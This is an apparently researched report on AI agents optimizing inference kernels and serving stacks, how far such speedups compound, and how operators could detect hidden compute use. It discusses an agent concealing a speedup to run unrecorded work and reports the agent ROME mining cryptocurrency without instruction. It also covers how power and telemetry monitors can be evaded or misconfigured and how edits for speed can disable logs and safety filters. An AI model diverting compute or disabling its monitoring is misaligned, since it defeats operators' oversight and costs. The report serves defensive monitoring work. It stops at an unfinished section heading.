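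A year later, Google DeepMind published an update on AlphaEvolve. daily.dev's summary of the update, *AlphaEvolve*, mentions circuits for Google's next AI chips, a 20% reduction in redundant database writes, and a doubling of training speed for a model at Klarna, a customer. The summary lists no new figure for Gemini's own kernels.

### Meta's KernelEvolve

The largest speedups on a company's live systems are for a different kind of model, the kind that chooses which advertisements people see. *KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at Meta, describes an agent system that writes kernels for these models. Meta has more than 1,500 of them, which make hundreds of trillions of predictions a day on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Meta. The agents' kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch code they replaced.

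Most of these kernels have little in common with those of a language model. Besides the neural network, an advertising model includes more than 200 kinds of data preparation, such as sorting numbers into ranges or turning categories into table positions. Few people outside Meta need fast kernels for these steps, especially on Meta's own chip. A plain PyTorch version may therefore be the best code available, so a 17-fold speedup over it is less surprising than it would be for matrix multiplication.

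A missing kernel can add more delay than a slow one. If even one of a model's preparation steps can't run on Meta's chip, Meta may have to run the preparation on separate CPU servers. The extra trip over the network adds 10 to 20 milliseconds, and the whole answer has to arrive in under 100 milliseconds. Even a mediocre new kernel can remove this delay.

The labour saved may matter as much as the speed. A specialist needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one type of chip, and Meta's engineers would have to repeat this for thousands of kernels with every new generation of hardware. KernelEvolve reduces the time to hours. Agents can therefore speed up many operations that were not worth weeks of a specialist's time.

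### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic has published more about Claude's performance on an optimization test than about its effect on the company's serving costs. Hume, who leads performance work there, designed a take-home test in which applicants speed up a program on a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people have taken it. Hume reports in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that Claude Opus 4 did better than most applicants within the original four hours. Hume then made the test harder and cut the time to two hours, and Opus 4.5 matched the best human result, which came from someone who had a lot of help from Claude 4.

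The task is to move 256 items through a tree of numbers for 16 rounds, scrambling each item's value at every step to decide which branch it takes next. Speed is measured in clock cycles of the simulated chip. According to the kernel engineer who writes as trirpi, the chip can do up to 60 arithmetic operations per cycle, but the original program was deliberately written to do one thing at a time and takes 147,734 cycles. In the two-hour version, people start from an improved program that takes 18,532 cycles, according to Mintlify.

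| Program | Cycles | Speedup over the original program | Speedup over the two-hour starting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 | 68 | 8.6 |
| Opus 4.5, casual session (about equal to the best person in two hours) | 1,790 | 83 | 10.4 |
| Opus 4.5, two hours with extra computation | 1,579 | 94 | 11.7 |
| Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours with extra computation | 1,487 | 99 | 12.5 |
| Opus 4.5, many hours with an improved setup | 1,363 | 108 | 13.6 |

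Most of the 99-fold speedup comes from how slow the starting program was, so it is less impressive than it looks next to OpenAI's 20%. Opus 4.5's best program is only 1.31 times as fast as the one that roughly matched the best human result in two hours. Hume writes that the fastest program anyone has submitted without a time limit is substantially faster still.

An agent's belief about the hardware limit can hold it back. Opus 4.5 passed Anthropic's hiring threshold in under an hour, then stopped because it had concluded that memory speed allowed nothing better. Most people reach the same conclusion. The program has to look up 256 × 16 = 4,096 numbers in the tree, and the chip can load two per cycle, so the lookups alone seem to require 2,048 cycles. Opus 4's best result was just above that number.

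But when Hume told Opus 4.5 what cycle count was possible, the model found a way around the limit. Hume doesn't reveal the trick, but it may rely on the fact that the top three levels of the tree contain only seven numbers, which a program can load once and use for all 256 items. An agent that knows how much more improvement is possible may keep searching when it would otherwise give up.

More recently, Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote a megakernel with a speedup of 18.71x on an Nvidia workstation GPU for a public megakernel benchmark, Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464*. One of the benchmark's maintainers called it the first genuine megakernel submitted. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the benchmark's official leaderboard shows the same result.

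We can't tell from either test how much Claude has saved on Anthropic's own servers. But Hume says the engineers' work has changed, and they now spend their time debugging difficult problems, designing systems, finding ways to verify that those systems work correctly, and simplifying Claude's code. This is consistent with Claude's large role in the port to AMD's GPUs.

### Which changes went live, and who approved them

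The companies say much more about their agents' speedups than about how the changes reached users:

| Agent | What it changed | Where the change ran | Known checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | Division of work among a GPU's cores | The stack that serves GPT-5.5 | None described |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Kernels, draft model, routing and settings | The stack that serves Sol | FpSan and a "human-led process" |
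| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Kernels for open-weight models | A chip not yet in service | None described |
| AlphaEvolve | A Gemini training kernel and job scheduling | Google's live systems, but not Gemini's inference | Automatic tests, and code that engineers can read |
| KernelEvolve | Kernels for advertising models | Meta's live systems | Automatic tests of correctness |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | A program for a simulated chip | A hiring test | None needed |

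Sol most likely worked on a copy of the live stack's code, which OpenAI then tested and installed, rather than editing a running server. OpenAI doesn't describe this step or say whether a person read each new kernel or only looked at test results. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* notes that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is simple enough for engineers to interpret and debug. Google's chip designers also checked one of AlphaEvolve's circuit changes before adding it to a future chip.

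OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company's general policy is for people to decide whether to deploy a system. It also reports that, among research tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Rewriting a production kernel can easily take a person that long, so "autonomously" may well include an engineer stepping in occasionally.

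## Do the gains feed on themselves or run out?

For one model on one set of chips, the gains run out. An agent that speeds up its own inference can search faster for the next improvement, but that only gets it to the hardware's speed limit sooner. New models and chips keep creating room for further gains, and changing the model itself can raise that limit.

### A loop with a ceiling

The argument for runaway gains starts from the fact that a faster agent gets through more experiments per day. It therefore finds its next speedup sooner, which makes it faster again. Suppose each round of work makes the agent 1.5 times as fast, the first round takes 10 days, and later rounds get shorter in proportion to the agent's speed. The second round then takes 6.7 days and the third 4.4. All the rounds together, however many there are, take

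10 ÷ (1 − 1/1.5) = 30 days,

so the agent would become infinitely fast within a month. That can't happen, because the chip has to do a minimum amount of work for every token.

A more realistic assumption is that each round captures a fixed share of the headroom that remains. The share applies on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1x to 2x counts as much as going from 2x to 4x. If *H* is the headroom at the start and *p* the share, the speedup after *n* rounds is

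H^(1 − (1 − p)^n).

With a headroom of 4 and a share of 0.3, the first round gives 4^0.3, or about 1.5x. The last column of this table again assumes that rounds get shorter in proportion to the agent's speed:

| Round | Speedup so far | Headroom left | Length without feedback | Length with full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 2.64 | 10 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 2.03 | 1.97 | 10 days | 6.6 days |
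| 3 | 2.49 | 1.61 | 10 days | 4.9 days |
| 4 | 2.87 | 1.39 | 10 days | 4.0 days |
| 5 | 3.17 | 1.26 | 10 days | 3.5 days |

Feedback cuts the total from 50 days to 29, but the agent ends up 3.17 times as fast either way and can never get past 4 times. A faster agent might also capture a larger share of the headroom in each round, which would bring it to the limit even sooner but wouldn't raise the limit.

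Real searches slow down in roughly this way. In Amazon's kernel search, Qu and colleagues found that 73% to 85% of the total gain in score, depending on the group of problems, came in the first 15% of the run. The score flattens out as kernels get faster, which exaggerates the slowdown, but the speedups themselves also grew more slowly as the run went on. On one problem, the best kernel was 25.36 times as fast as the baseline after about a third of the run and 27.36 times as fast by the end. Some of the later work only made up for a 6% loss from a ban on kernels that timed several versions of themselves and picked the fastest.

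### What the loop waits for

Full feedback requires faster thinking to shorten the whole round, but agents that tune a serving stack spend most of their time waiting for tests. Lee and colleagues measured this in a 24-hour run on GLM-5.3-Flash, using the simpler loop that tests every change on the GPUs. Tests occupied the server for 18.8 hours, nearly 80% of the run.

A test took about 1.3 hours. The loop measured five loads each time because a change can help at one load and hurt at another. Measuring took only 25.6 minutes of a typical test. Another 44.5 minutes went to loading the weights, setting aside memory for the KV cache, warming up the engine and other preparation. Of the 17 changes that reached this stage, the loop rejected eight, and another three failed to run properly. Testing those eleven took 11.3 hours.

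Meanwhile, the agents were mostly idle. The loop had eight slots, each for one change in progress. The average slot was empty for 449 minutes, or 89% of the time, and in use for 36 minutes of writing code and 21 minutes of checking that it worked. Each accepted change can move the bottleneck to a different part of the stack, so the loop finished testing one set of changes before it picked the next.

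In a loop like this, faster inference helps very little. No test was running for 5.2 of the 24 hours, or 22% of the time. Even if the agents spent all of that time thinking, which is a generous assumption, infinitely fast agents would make the loop only 1.28 times as fast (24 ÷ 18.8). Agents with a speedup of 1.44, the upper estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, would make it 1.07 times as fast. A better serving stack barely shortens the tests either, because the loop measures each load for a fixed five minutes and preparation takes longer than that. If only the 22% of each round without tests shrinks as the agents get faster, the five rounds in the table take 45 days instead of 29.

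Adding agents doesn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues' full system, A2Optimizer, reached a set speedup after 13.3 hours with two slots, 19.9 with four and 11.3 with eight. Going from two slots to eight raised the number of accepted changes from 19 to 41, but the number per slot fell from 9.5 to 5.1.

The odd result for four slots may be chance, since each setting had only one run. When Huang, Du and colleagues repeated a search for fast CPU kernels three times with the same agent, the speedup of a typical kernel varied by 9.7%. Timing the same finished code again changed the result by only 0.2%. So even with very precise timing, it can take several complete searches to tell which search method is better.

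Qu and colleagues ran into the same bottleneck when their agents queued for GPUs that were mostly idle. They conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, rather than the number of agents, limits how far such a search can grow. They haven't tested this by varying the number of agents.

One of their experiments does support it. They compared two ways of choosing which kernel to work on next, a language model and a fixed formula, running each for 24 hours. The language model's search found the faster kernel on 35 of 38 problems, but it also produced 2.4 times as many correct kernels, mostly because it kept more agents busy. When Qu and colleagues compared equal numbers of kernels, the language model's search was ahead on only 15 of the 38. Its choices were no better than the formula's, so its lead came from the extra attempts.

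The same run also had a form of feedback unrelated to inference speed. Agents diagnosed faults in the testing system and wrote fixes, which people approved. One set of fixes coincided with the 3.6-fold rise in tested kernels per hour, a much larger gain than a faster model could have achieved in Lee and colleagues' loop. But this source of speed also runs out once the GPUs are busy with useful tests, because a queue has only a limited amount of waste to remove.

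### How far simulation helps

A2Optimizer's simulator relieves the bottleneck by replacing most of the GPU tests. On GLM-5.3-Flash, this cut the GPU time per change from about 1.2 hours to about 15 minutes. Across four models, the system reached the simpler loop's best throughput 3.9 times sooner on average. The figure ranged from 1.1 times for GPT-OSS-120B to 15.1 times for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, where the simpler loop had achieved very little.

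After a full day, though, throughput with A2Optimizer was at most 11% higher than with the simpler loop. On GLM-5.3-Flash, A2Optimizer had accepted 41 changes and the simpler loop six. We would expect so many extra changes to add so little throughput if the first few had captured most of the available gain. Interactivity was up to 38% higher, so the additional changes had some value. A day is also too short to show that either system had reached a limit.

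A simulator can't replace the GPUs completely. Every new kernel and every test of correctness still has to run on a real chip. The simulator also can't predict savings in CPU work, which show up only in the periodic GPU tests. Running these tests after every 16 changes instead of every eight cut the time to reach the target speedup from 13.0 hours to 9.8. But the run with fewer tests accepted none of the savings in CPU work that had contributed so much to the other run.

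Before each correction, the simulator's throughput predictions were off by 6% to 7% on average, more than ten times the 0.5% improvement required to accept a change. Much of that error probably affects the old and new versions equally and cancels out in the comparison. Even so, some of the smallest accepted changes may have had no effect on throughput.

### New models and chips reopen the search

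The strongest reason to expect continuing gains is that the best settings and kernels keep changing. They depend on the model, the chip, the workload and how long users will wait, so a change in any of these calls for a new search. According to Lee and colleagues, companies that rent out open-weight models can usually offer a new one on the day of its release, but tuning it can take months. By then, the next model has often been released.

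Under these conditions, a faster loop has lasting value even though it doesn't raise the limit. Suppose a new model replaces the old one every 50 days and always starts with a headroom of 4. With the ten-day rounds from the table, the server averages 2.0 times its starting speed over the model's lifetime. With one-day rounds, it gets close to the limit within two weeks and averages 3.7 times its starting speed. The same chips do almost twice as much work because they spend less time running badly tuned software.

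Each speedup is relative to that model's own untuned server, so the gains don't compound from one model to the next. If engineers or agents make three models in a row four times as fast, the third doesn't run 64 times as fast as the first did before tuning.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, gives a similar example from training. A company uses 60% of its chips' computing capacity, then buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers the figure to 40%. Its engineers bring the figure back to 60%, which is a real 1.5x speedup, but the company uses its chips no better than it did before the purchase. Counting both the new chips and the 1.5x as progress counts part of the gain twice.

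For a fixed setup, the post's author guesses that such engineering might bring a factor of 20 over a hasty first version, and perhaps 3 over a version that people have already worked on for months. According to the post, these gains can't continue exponentially, since a chip can't be more than 100% busy and a number can't take up less than one bit. The author says they have no expertise in the subject, but the guesses are in line with other evidence. AMD's engineers made DeepSeek V4 more than 100 times as fast in its first weeks on their chips, while a well-tuned server on Nvidia's H200 didn't improve in four months.

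Changes that lower the bound are also limited. Once an agent has cut the weights from 16 bits to 4, another factor of four would leave only one bit, and even three bits are usually too few. For further gains, the agent would have to change the model.

### Why AI gets three times cheaper every year

Estimates of yearly progress in inference seem to contradict the idea of a ceiling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, or about 3 after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and market competition. At a factor of 3 per year, fourfold headroom would be used up in 15 months.

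Their method starts with what it costs to run a complete benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time, for dates between April 2024 and October 2025. They then fitted the equation

ln(price) = a + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × t,

where *t* is the time in years and the middle term allows for better models costing more. The number *c* shows how prices change when the score stays the same. A value of −1.1, for example, would mean that prices fall by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3, every year. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

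Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation with open-weight models to remove the effect of competition. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The researchers then divided the result by the fall in hardware prices.

Rates of decline vary widely around the average. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, prices fell 31-fold per year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, there were only 21 prices, and the results are compatible with no progress.

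Prices are also an imperfect measure of efficiency because they partly reflect how quickly providers answer, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of their analysis. They chose the cheapest provider of each model to reduce this problem. It's hard to do better because companies generally don't publish their real costs.

One of the study's cross-checks suggests slower progress. Gundlach and colleagues compare their factor of 3 per year with measured energy efficiency, which rose by a factor of 3.1 on the same hardware between 2023 and 2025. If that gain took two years, the rate was only about 1.8 times per year.

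These estimates are hard to apply to faster serving, mainly because they let the model change. They track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is usually a different model each year. The 2026 blog post accepts the factor of 3 but attributes most of it to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them reach scores that used to require a much bigger model. Changing the software that serves an old model would not produce that saving.

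Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much as an o4-mini token. All of the saving came from using fewer tokens.

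Epoch AI also suspects that benchmark scores overstate the abilities of distilled models, which seem to be more brittle in other uses. If so, the price of equally useful work has fallen more slowly than the price of achieving a given benchmark score.

In their earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues separated two sources of progress. Models need fewer active parameters (weights used for each token) to reach a given score, and the cost per parameter has fallen, which includes the effects of methods such as KV caching and speculative decoding. Only the fall in cost per parameter could reflect a speedup of a fixed model, and it was relatively small among the best models. A factor of 3 per year is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent can speed up a serving stack.

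It may be a better guide to what agents could achieve if they also trained the models. An agent that distils its own model into a smaller one escapes the old hardware bound, and its successor could do the same again. Each round then includes a training run and a much broader evaluation, since the new model may have lost abilities that a short test doesn't cover. Epoch AI expects a limit here too, with models below some size unable to be capable general agents however well their developers distil them.

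### Can faster inference make up for a shortage of chips?

Inference speed is part of a wider debate about whether AI could keep accelerating its own development through better software alone, or whether a fixed supply of chips would hold it back. It determines how many agents the same chips can run. Gundlach and colleagues concluded in their earlier analysis that limits on hardware and investment would keep an AI workforce from growing overwhelmingly fast unless algorithmic progress accelerates.

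Faster inference can relieve the shortage to some extent. Imagine a company with 100 GPUs, of which 50 run research agents and 50 run the agents' experiments. If inference becomes twice as fast, 25 GPUs can do all the agents' work, and the other 25 can move to experiments. The company now runs 1.5 times as many experiments with the same amount of thinking. Even infinitely fast inference would only double the number of experiments, however, because the company has only 100 GPUs. (Experiments that consist mostly of running a model would speed up too, which would raise the limit.)

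People disagree about how far extra thinking can replace experiments. If agents with more time to think can choose better experiments, or get the same information from smaller ones, a fixed number of chips limits them less. In A2Optimizer, a small example of this, agents kept a simulator up to date with their own code, which replaced roughly four-fifths of the GPU time per change. But in the language model's contest with the fixed formula, more thought about what to try next gave no advantage for the same number of tests.

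The answer also depends on how much better software could get. The blog post describes two views. One is that people working on a machine-learning problem soon get close to the best they can do with the available data and hardware. The other is that many improvements remain undiscovered, which would take thousands of person-years to find and would together make the same work many times more efficient. The post favors the first view and cites the history of language models as support, though not strong evidence.

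For one model on fixed hardware, the measurements better fit the view that gains run out, since most tuned kernels and servers could run only about two to four times faster before reaching the hardware's limits. The measurements are little help in predicting gains from new models, because a hardware limit applies only to a given calculation, which a new design can change. If agents could do thousands of person-years of research in a few months, the view that gains feed on themselves would also matter much more in practice.

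### What Google DeepMind has reported

If the gains from faster inference and other automated work were already compounding, the companies that build the models should be among the first to notice. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved.

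In an interview published a few weeks later, on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve the next models.

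Both statements could be true. AI can contribute a lot to each new model without speeding up overall progress if each advance takes more work than the last. Progress may also have sped up after the data for the October report was collected. The company may have had reasons to be cautious in a safety report and enthusiastic in an interview. The October finding deserves more weight because it specifically addresses whether overall development has accelerated, while "a major factor" could describe almost any sizeable contribution.

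Neither statement isolates the effect of faster inference, and neither do OpenAI's results. GPT-5.5 made token generation over 20% faster by April, and GPT-5.6 Sol achieved a larger gain by July. But Sol was a more capable model working on a new model's serving stack, so the larger gain doesn't show that the earlier speedup helped. To test that, a company would have to give the same agent the same tuning task on a slow server and on a fast one, and compare how far it got in a day.

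## How much unrecorded work could an unreported speedup pay for?

A 1.5x speedup frees a third of a workload's GPU time. An operator who knows about the speedup can serve more users or rent fewer chips. If the operator doesn't know, the GPUs could run unrecorded work in that time and still answer every recorded request on time. We know of no published case of an agent speeding up its own serving stack and hiding the gain.

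### The free share of a fleet

To budget GPU time, an operator divides the expected number of tokens by the number that one GPU produces per hour. Suppose 1,000 GPUs each produce 3.6 million tokens per hour, and users want 3.6 billion. The budget then shows a fully occupied fleet. If the software becomes *s* times as fast, the same tokens take only 1/*s* of the time, so the free share is

1 − 1/s.

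| Speedup | Free share | Free GPUs out of 1,000 | Possible extra work, relative to the recorded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 200 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 333 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 750 | 300% |

The percentages in the last column are higher because the free GPUs also run the faster software. OpenAI's figures imply a speedup of 1.25 from GPT-5.6 Sol's kernel work. A well-tuned kernel or server can usually be sped up further by a factor of about 4 at most.

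The speedup in the formula must be end-to-end. If a kernel that takes up 20% of the running time becomes four times as fast, that frees 15% of the fleet, not 75%. Existing idle time adds to the free capacity. If the recorded work kept the fleet busy only 60% of the time, 40% was already free, and a speedup of 1.5 raises that to 60%.

The nearest known case involved diverted GPUs but no speedup. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), a team affiliated with Alibaba found that an agent, ROME, had tried to mine cryptocurrency during its training without being instructed to. The team said the mining took computing power away from training and raised costs, as quoted in The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The team noticed only because a firewall flagged strange activity from the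 training servers, according to heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*. If a hidden speedup had offset the computing power used for mining, training would have cost no more than expected, so its cost would not have been a clue.

### Compute accounting

Researchers who study how countries could verify AI treaties have worked on a similar problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe compute accounting, in which an inspector checks whether the declared uses of a group of chips explain nearly all of the computing they did. One of their methods uses the formula

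chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization),

where utilization is the share of the chip's peak computing rate that goes into necessary operations.

Suppose 1,000 GPUs work for an hour at 20% utilization, and the inspector assumes 20%. The formula accounts for all 1,000 GPU hours. If better software raises utilization to 30%, the same work takes 667 GPU hours, but the formula still accounts for 1,000. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a high utilization. If the inspector assumes 40%, the formula accounts for 500 GPU hours, and a speedup of up to 2x cannot free any GPU time that the inspector would miss.

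This caution causes false alarms, because an honest operator at 20% utilization can't account for half of its GPU hours. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilization achievable in practice, rather than a large overestimate, and helping operators reach it.

Less has been published on how companies account for their own compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track how they divide their compute among research activities, because automation could shift more of it to running models internally. It notes that systems for classifying that use still need to be developed.

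### The hardware bound as a worst case

An operator can use the hardware bound, the maximum number of tokens per GPU hour with any software, instead of guessing the best achievable utilization. If that maximum is *H* times the recorded throughput (a headroom of *H*), the recorded work needs at least 1/*H* of the time it takes now. That leaves at most 1 − 1/*H* of the time for unrecorded work, which is the same formula with headroom in place of the speedup.

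When 2,048-token histories of Qwen-2.5-7B fill an H100's memory, the chip can produce at most about 23,000 tokens per second, or 83 million per hour. If the records show 60 million per GPU hour, at most 28% of the time is free. If they show 10 million, up to 88% could be free, although the server may simply be badly tuned. The worst case is therefore informative only for a well-tuned stack. (A full calculation would also include the time for prefill, which makes the free share smaller.)

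Tuning can narrow the gap between a serving engine's throughput and the theoretical maximum. *NanoFlow* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reached 68.5% of that maximum running Llama 2 70B on eight A100s, by overlapping arithmetic, memory access and communication between chips. It was on average 1.91 times as fast as existing engines, so those reached about 36%. An operator who compared throughput with the maximum would have been unable to account for up to 64% of the machine's time before the speedup and about 32% after it. An operator who still expected the old speed would not have noticed that 48% of the machine's time had become free.

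The worst case holds only if the operator knows which model is running and how it is being run. For example, an H100 that serves Qwen-2.5-7B to a single user at 180 tokens per second seems to have at most 17% of its time free, because the limit with 16-bit weights is 218 tokens per second. If the server actually uses 4-bit weights, the limit is about 850, and up to 79% of its time could be free. Switching to a smaller model or using speculative decoding has the same effect.

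The records also have to separate cached prompt tokens from new ones. For the typical coding-agent request described earlier, an operator who treated all prompt tokens as new would overestimate the GPU time needed fourfold.

### What a legitimate speedup changes

Operators already collect most of the data they need. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the usage records that providers create for each request, with counts of input, output and sometimes reasoning tokens. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists chip-hours, power draw and network use among the data that computing providers collect for commercial reasons. A speedup affects each quantity differently, even if users ask for exactly the same work:

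| Quantity | Effect of a legitimate speedup | Baseline to reset |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | None, unless the agent's own code now makes fewer | Requests per task, if that code changed |
| Tokens | Little from faster kernels, but quantization can lengthen reasoning and caching reduces newly processed input | Tokens per task and the cached share |
| GPU hours in use | Fall by a share of 1 − 1/s | GPU hours per million tokens |
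| Utilization | GPUs are busy for less time but usually do more per busy second | Both measures |
| Power | Often higher while a GPU is busy, but usually less energy per token | Energy per token and the pattern over time |
| Network traffic | Unchanged to and from users, but often different between chips | Traffic between chips |

Nvidia's standard utilization counter measures the share of time in which any kernel is running, so a GPU that mostly waits for memory can show 100%. Counting operations is more informative, but a chip may do more of them than the finished work seems to require. In the earlier example of speculative decoding, the main model processes about 1.5 times as many tokens as the engine keeps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example from training, where chips repeat some calculations to save memory and do 1.5 times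 the declared number of operations.

Power readings can also understate unrecorded work if the operator doesn't know about a speedup. Suppose a GPU draws 500 watts when busy and 100 when idle, and a speedup of 1.25 raises the busy draw to 550. An hour's worth of work now takes 48 minutes. If the GPU idles for the other 12, it uses 460 watt-hours over the hour instead of 500. If it does unrecorded work in that time, it uses 550. That is 20% more than an operator who knows about the speedup would expect, but only 10% more than the old baseline.

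Most alarms go off when use is too high, but a legitimate speedup usually lowers use, so the operator has to lower the thresholds deliberately. Suppose recorded work occupies 800 GPUs and an alarm goes off at 880, which leaves room for 80 GPUs of unrecorded work. After a speedup of 1.5, the recorded work needs only 533 GPUs. If the threshold stays at 880, unrecorded work could occupy 347 GPUs without setting off the alarm.

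The operator needs to reset the thresholds after any change to the engine, its settings, the number format, the model or the chips. The same applies when the mix of requests changes, because longer histories lower the number of tokens per GPU hour even on the same software. The operator can find the new rate by running the same sample of requests on the old and new versions.

### How much computation a power meter can rule out

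A power meter outside the chip doesn't rely on the serving stack's own records. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that total energy use is a surprisingly poor measure of how much computation took place. They calculated that even a perfect meter, with the number format of the declared work confirmed, couldn't rule out undeclared work on an A100 of up to 1.16 times the 16-bit operations the chip can do in the same time. In practice, they demonstrated undeclared work of at least 0.41 times that number.

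The limit can exceed 1 because an A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Half an hour of freed time could fit as many 8-bit operations as an hour of 16-bit work. Energy per operation varies by a factor of 13.5 between number formats and 1.88 between different input values, so a speedup that changes the number format can make an old energy baseline nearly useless.

If the inspector can rerun the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed, the limit falls to 0.34. It falls to 0.059 under further assumptions, mainly that undeclared work uses as much energy per operation as a real language-model layer. Kimpson and colleagues say that no ready-to-use method exists for confirming the clock speed, and their figures cover single GPUs rather than a whole data centre.

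### Identifying the kind of work

Power measurements are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine standard measurements from Nvidia GPUs once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

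These readings come through software on the monitored machine. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current probe around an H200's power cables. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Training stands out mainly because each step ends with a weight update, which inference doesn't have.

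A single power meter for a whole data centre might be enough to detect training in some cases. In large training runs, thousands of GPUs alternate between calculating and exchanging results, roughly once a second, so their combined power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because requests keep joining and leaving the batch. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports detecting at least 96% of undisguised training runs from this difference, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It tests the method only on simulated data.

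Network traffic should also differ between training and serving. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that copies of a model in training exchange gradients, which contain one number for every weight. For Qwen-2.5-7B, that is about 15 GB per exchange at 16 bits. A model server sends no gradients. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites 95% accuracy for detecting training from combined network, power and chip data. We know of no measured accuracy for network traffic alone.

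The main weakness of these methods against unreported speedups is that they are designed to detect training. An agent could also use the freed GPU time to run more copies of its own model, which would look much like the recorded inference. Only comparing tokens with GPU hours would be likely to reveal the extra copies.

Another approach is to flag any activity that differs from the declared work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of an H200 during prefill, decode and idle periods, and fitted a model to the recordings. On a separate day, a monitor using this model detected all 188 periods of training Kimpson had inserted into the inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

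The method could also reveal a speedup because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a change that raises utilization beyond the assumed level could produce an unfamiliar physical pattern. Nobody seems to have tested this with a faster serving stack, but Kimpson tested a monitor whose recordings left out some of the declared work. Without recordings of idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. An operator who installs new kernels may face similar false alarms until the monitor has recordings of the new version.

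The new recordings have to go into both the monitor's model of normal work and the data that set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson used idle recordings only for the threshold, the model still scored idle periods as abnormal, which raised the threshold too far. The monitor then missed all 188 periods of training, but it seemed to be working perfectly because it raised no alarms on declared work. An operator can catch this mistake by running some known training after every reset. The correctly fitted monitor flagged all of Kimpson's ordinary training samples, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%.

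## How can an operator check a serving stack that an agent may edit?

An operator can rerun a sample of live answers on a copy of the model that the agent can't edit, and keep logs, filters and usage counts out of the agent's reach. Together with a rule that delays each release by a day or two, these measures might reduce the server's output by less than 2%. But even a careful operator can miss rare faults, and monitors that rely on an agent's written reasoning are becoming less dependable.

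These checks matter because much of an operator's monitoring runs inside the serving stack. The engine counts the tokens it produces, and the software around it often writes the logs and passes text to harmful-content filters. This work takes time, so an agent told to make the server faster has a reason to change it. When OpenAI's staff sped up the connection between Codex and the server, they changed some harmful-content classifiers to read only the new input.

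An edit made for speed can accidentally switch off a log or a filter, or change the model's answers without anyone noticing. Anthropic has described accidents of both kinds in its own systems, but did not attribute them to an agent. An agent could also interfere with its monitoring on purpose, but we know of no case where one did so by editing its own serving stack.

### When the filters stop running

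From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations. Roughly 50,000 people had access during that time.

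The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message in them. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the model. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse. But Anthropic's February risk report did not consider these platforms, and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also now thinks it is more likely to have similar faults it doesn't know about.

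An agent could cause the same fault by removing a function call that seems to contribute nothing to the output. To catch this, an operator can send test requests that should trigger each filter and check that each one is blocked and logged. The tests need to cover every route that users take. A test through Anthropic's ordinary interface would have passed, because only the contractors' traffic bypassed the filters. Counting flags would also have helped, since hundreds of deliberate attempts to get dangerous answers left no record.

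### Three faults that changed Claude's answers

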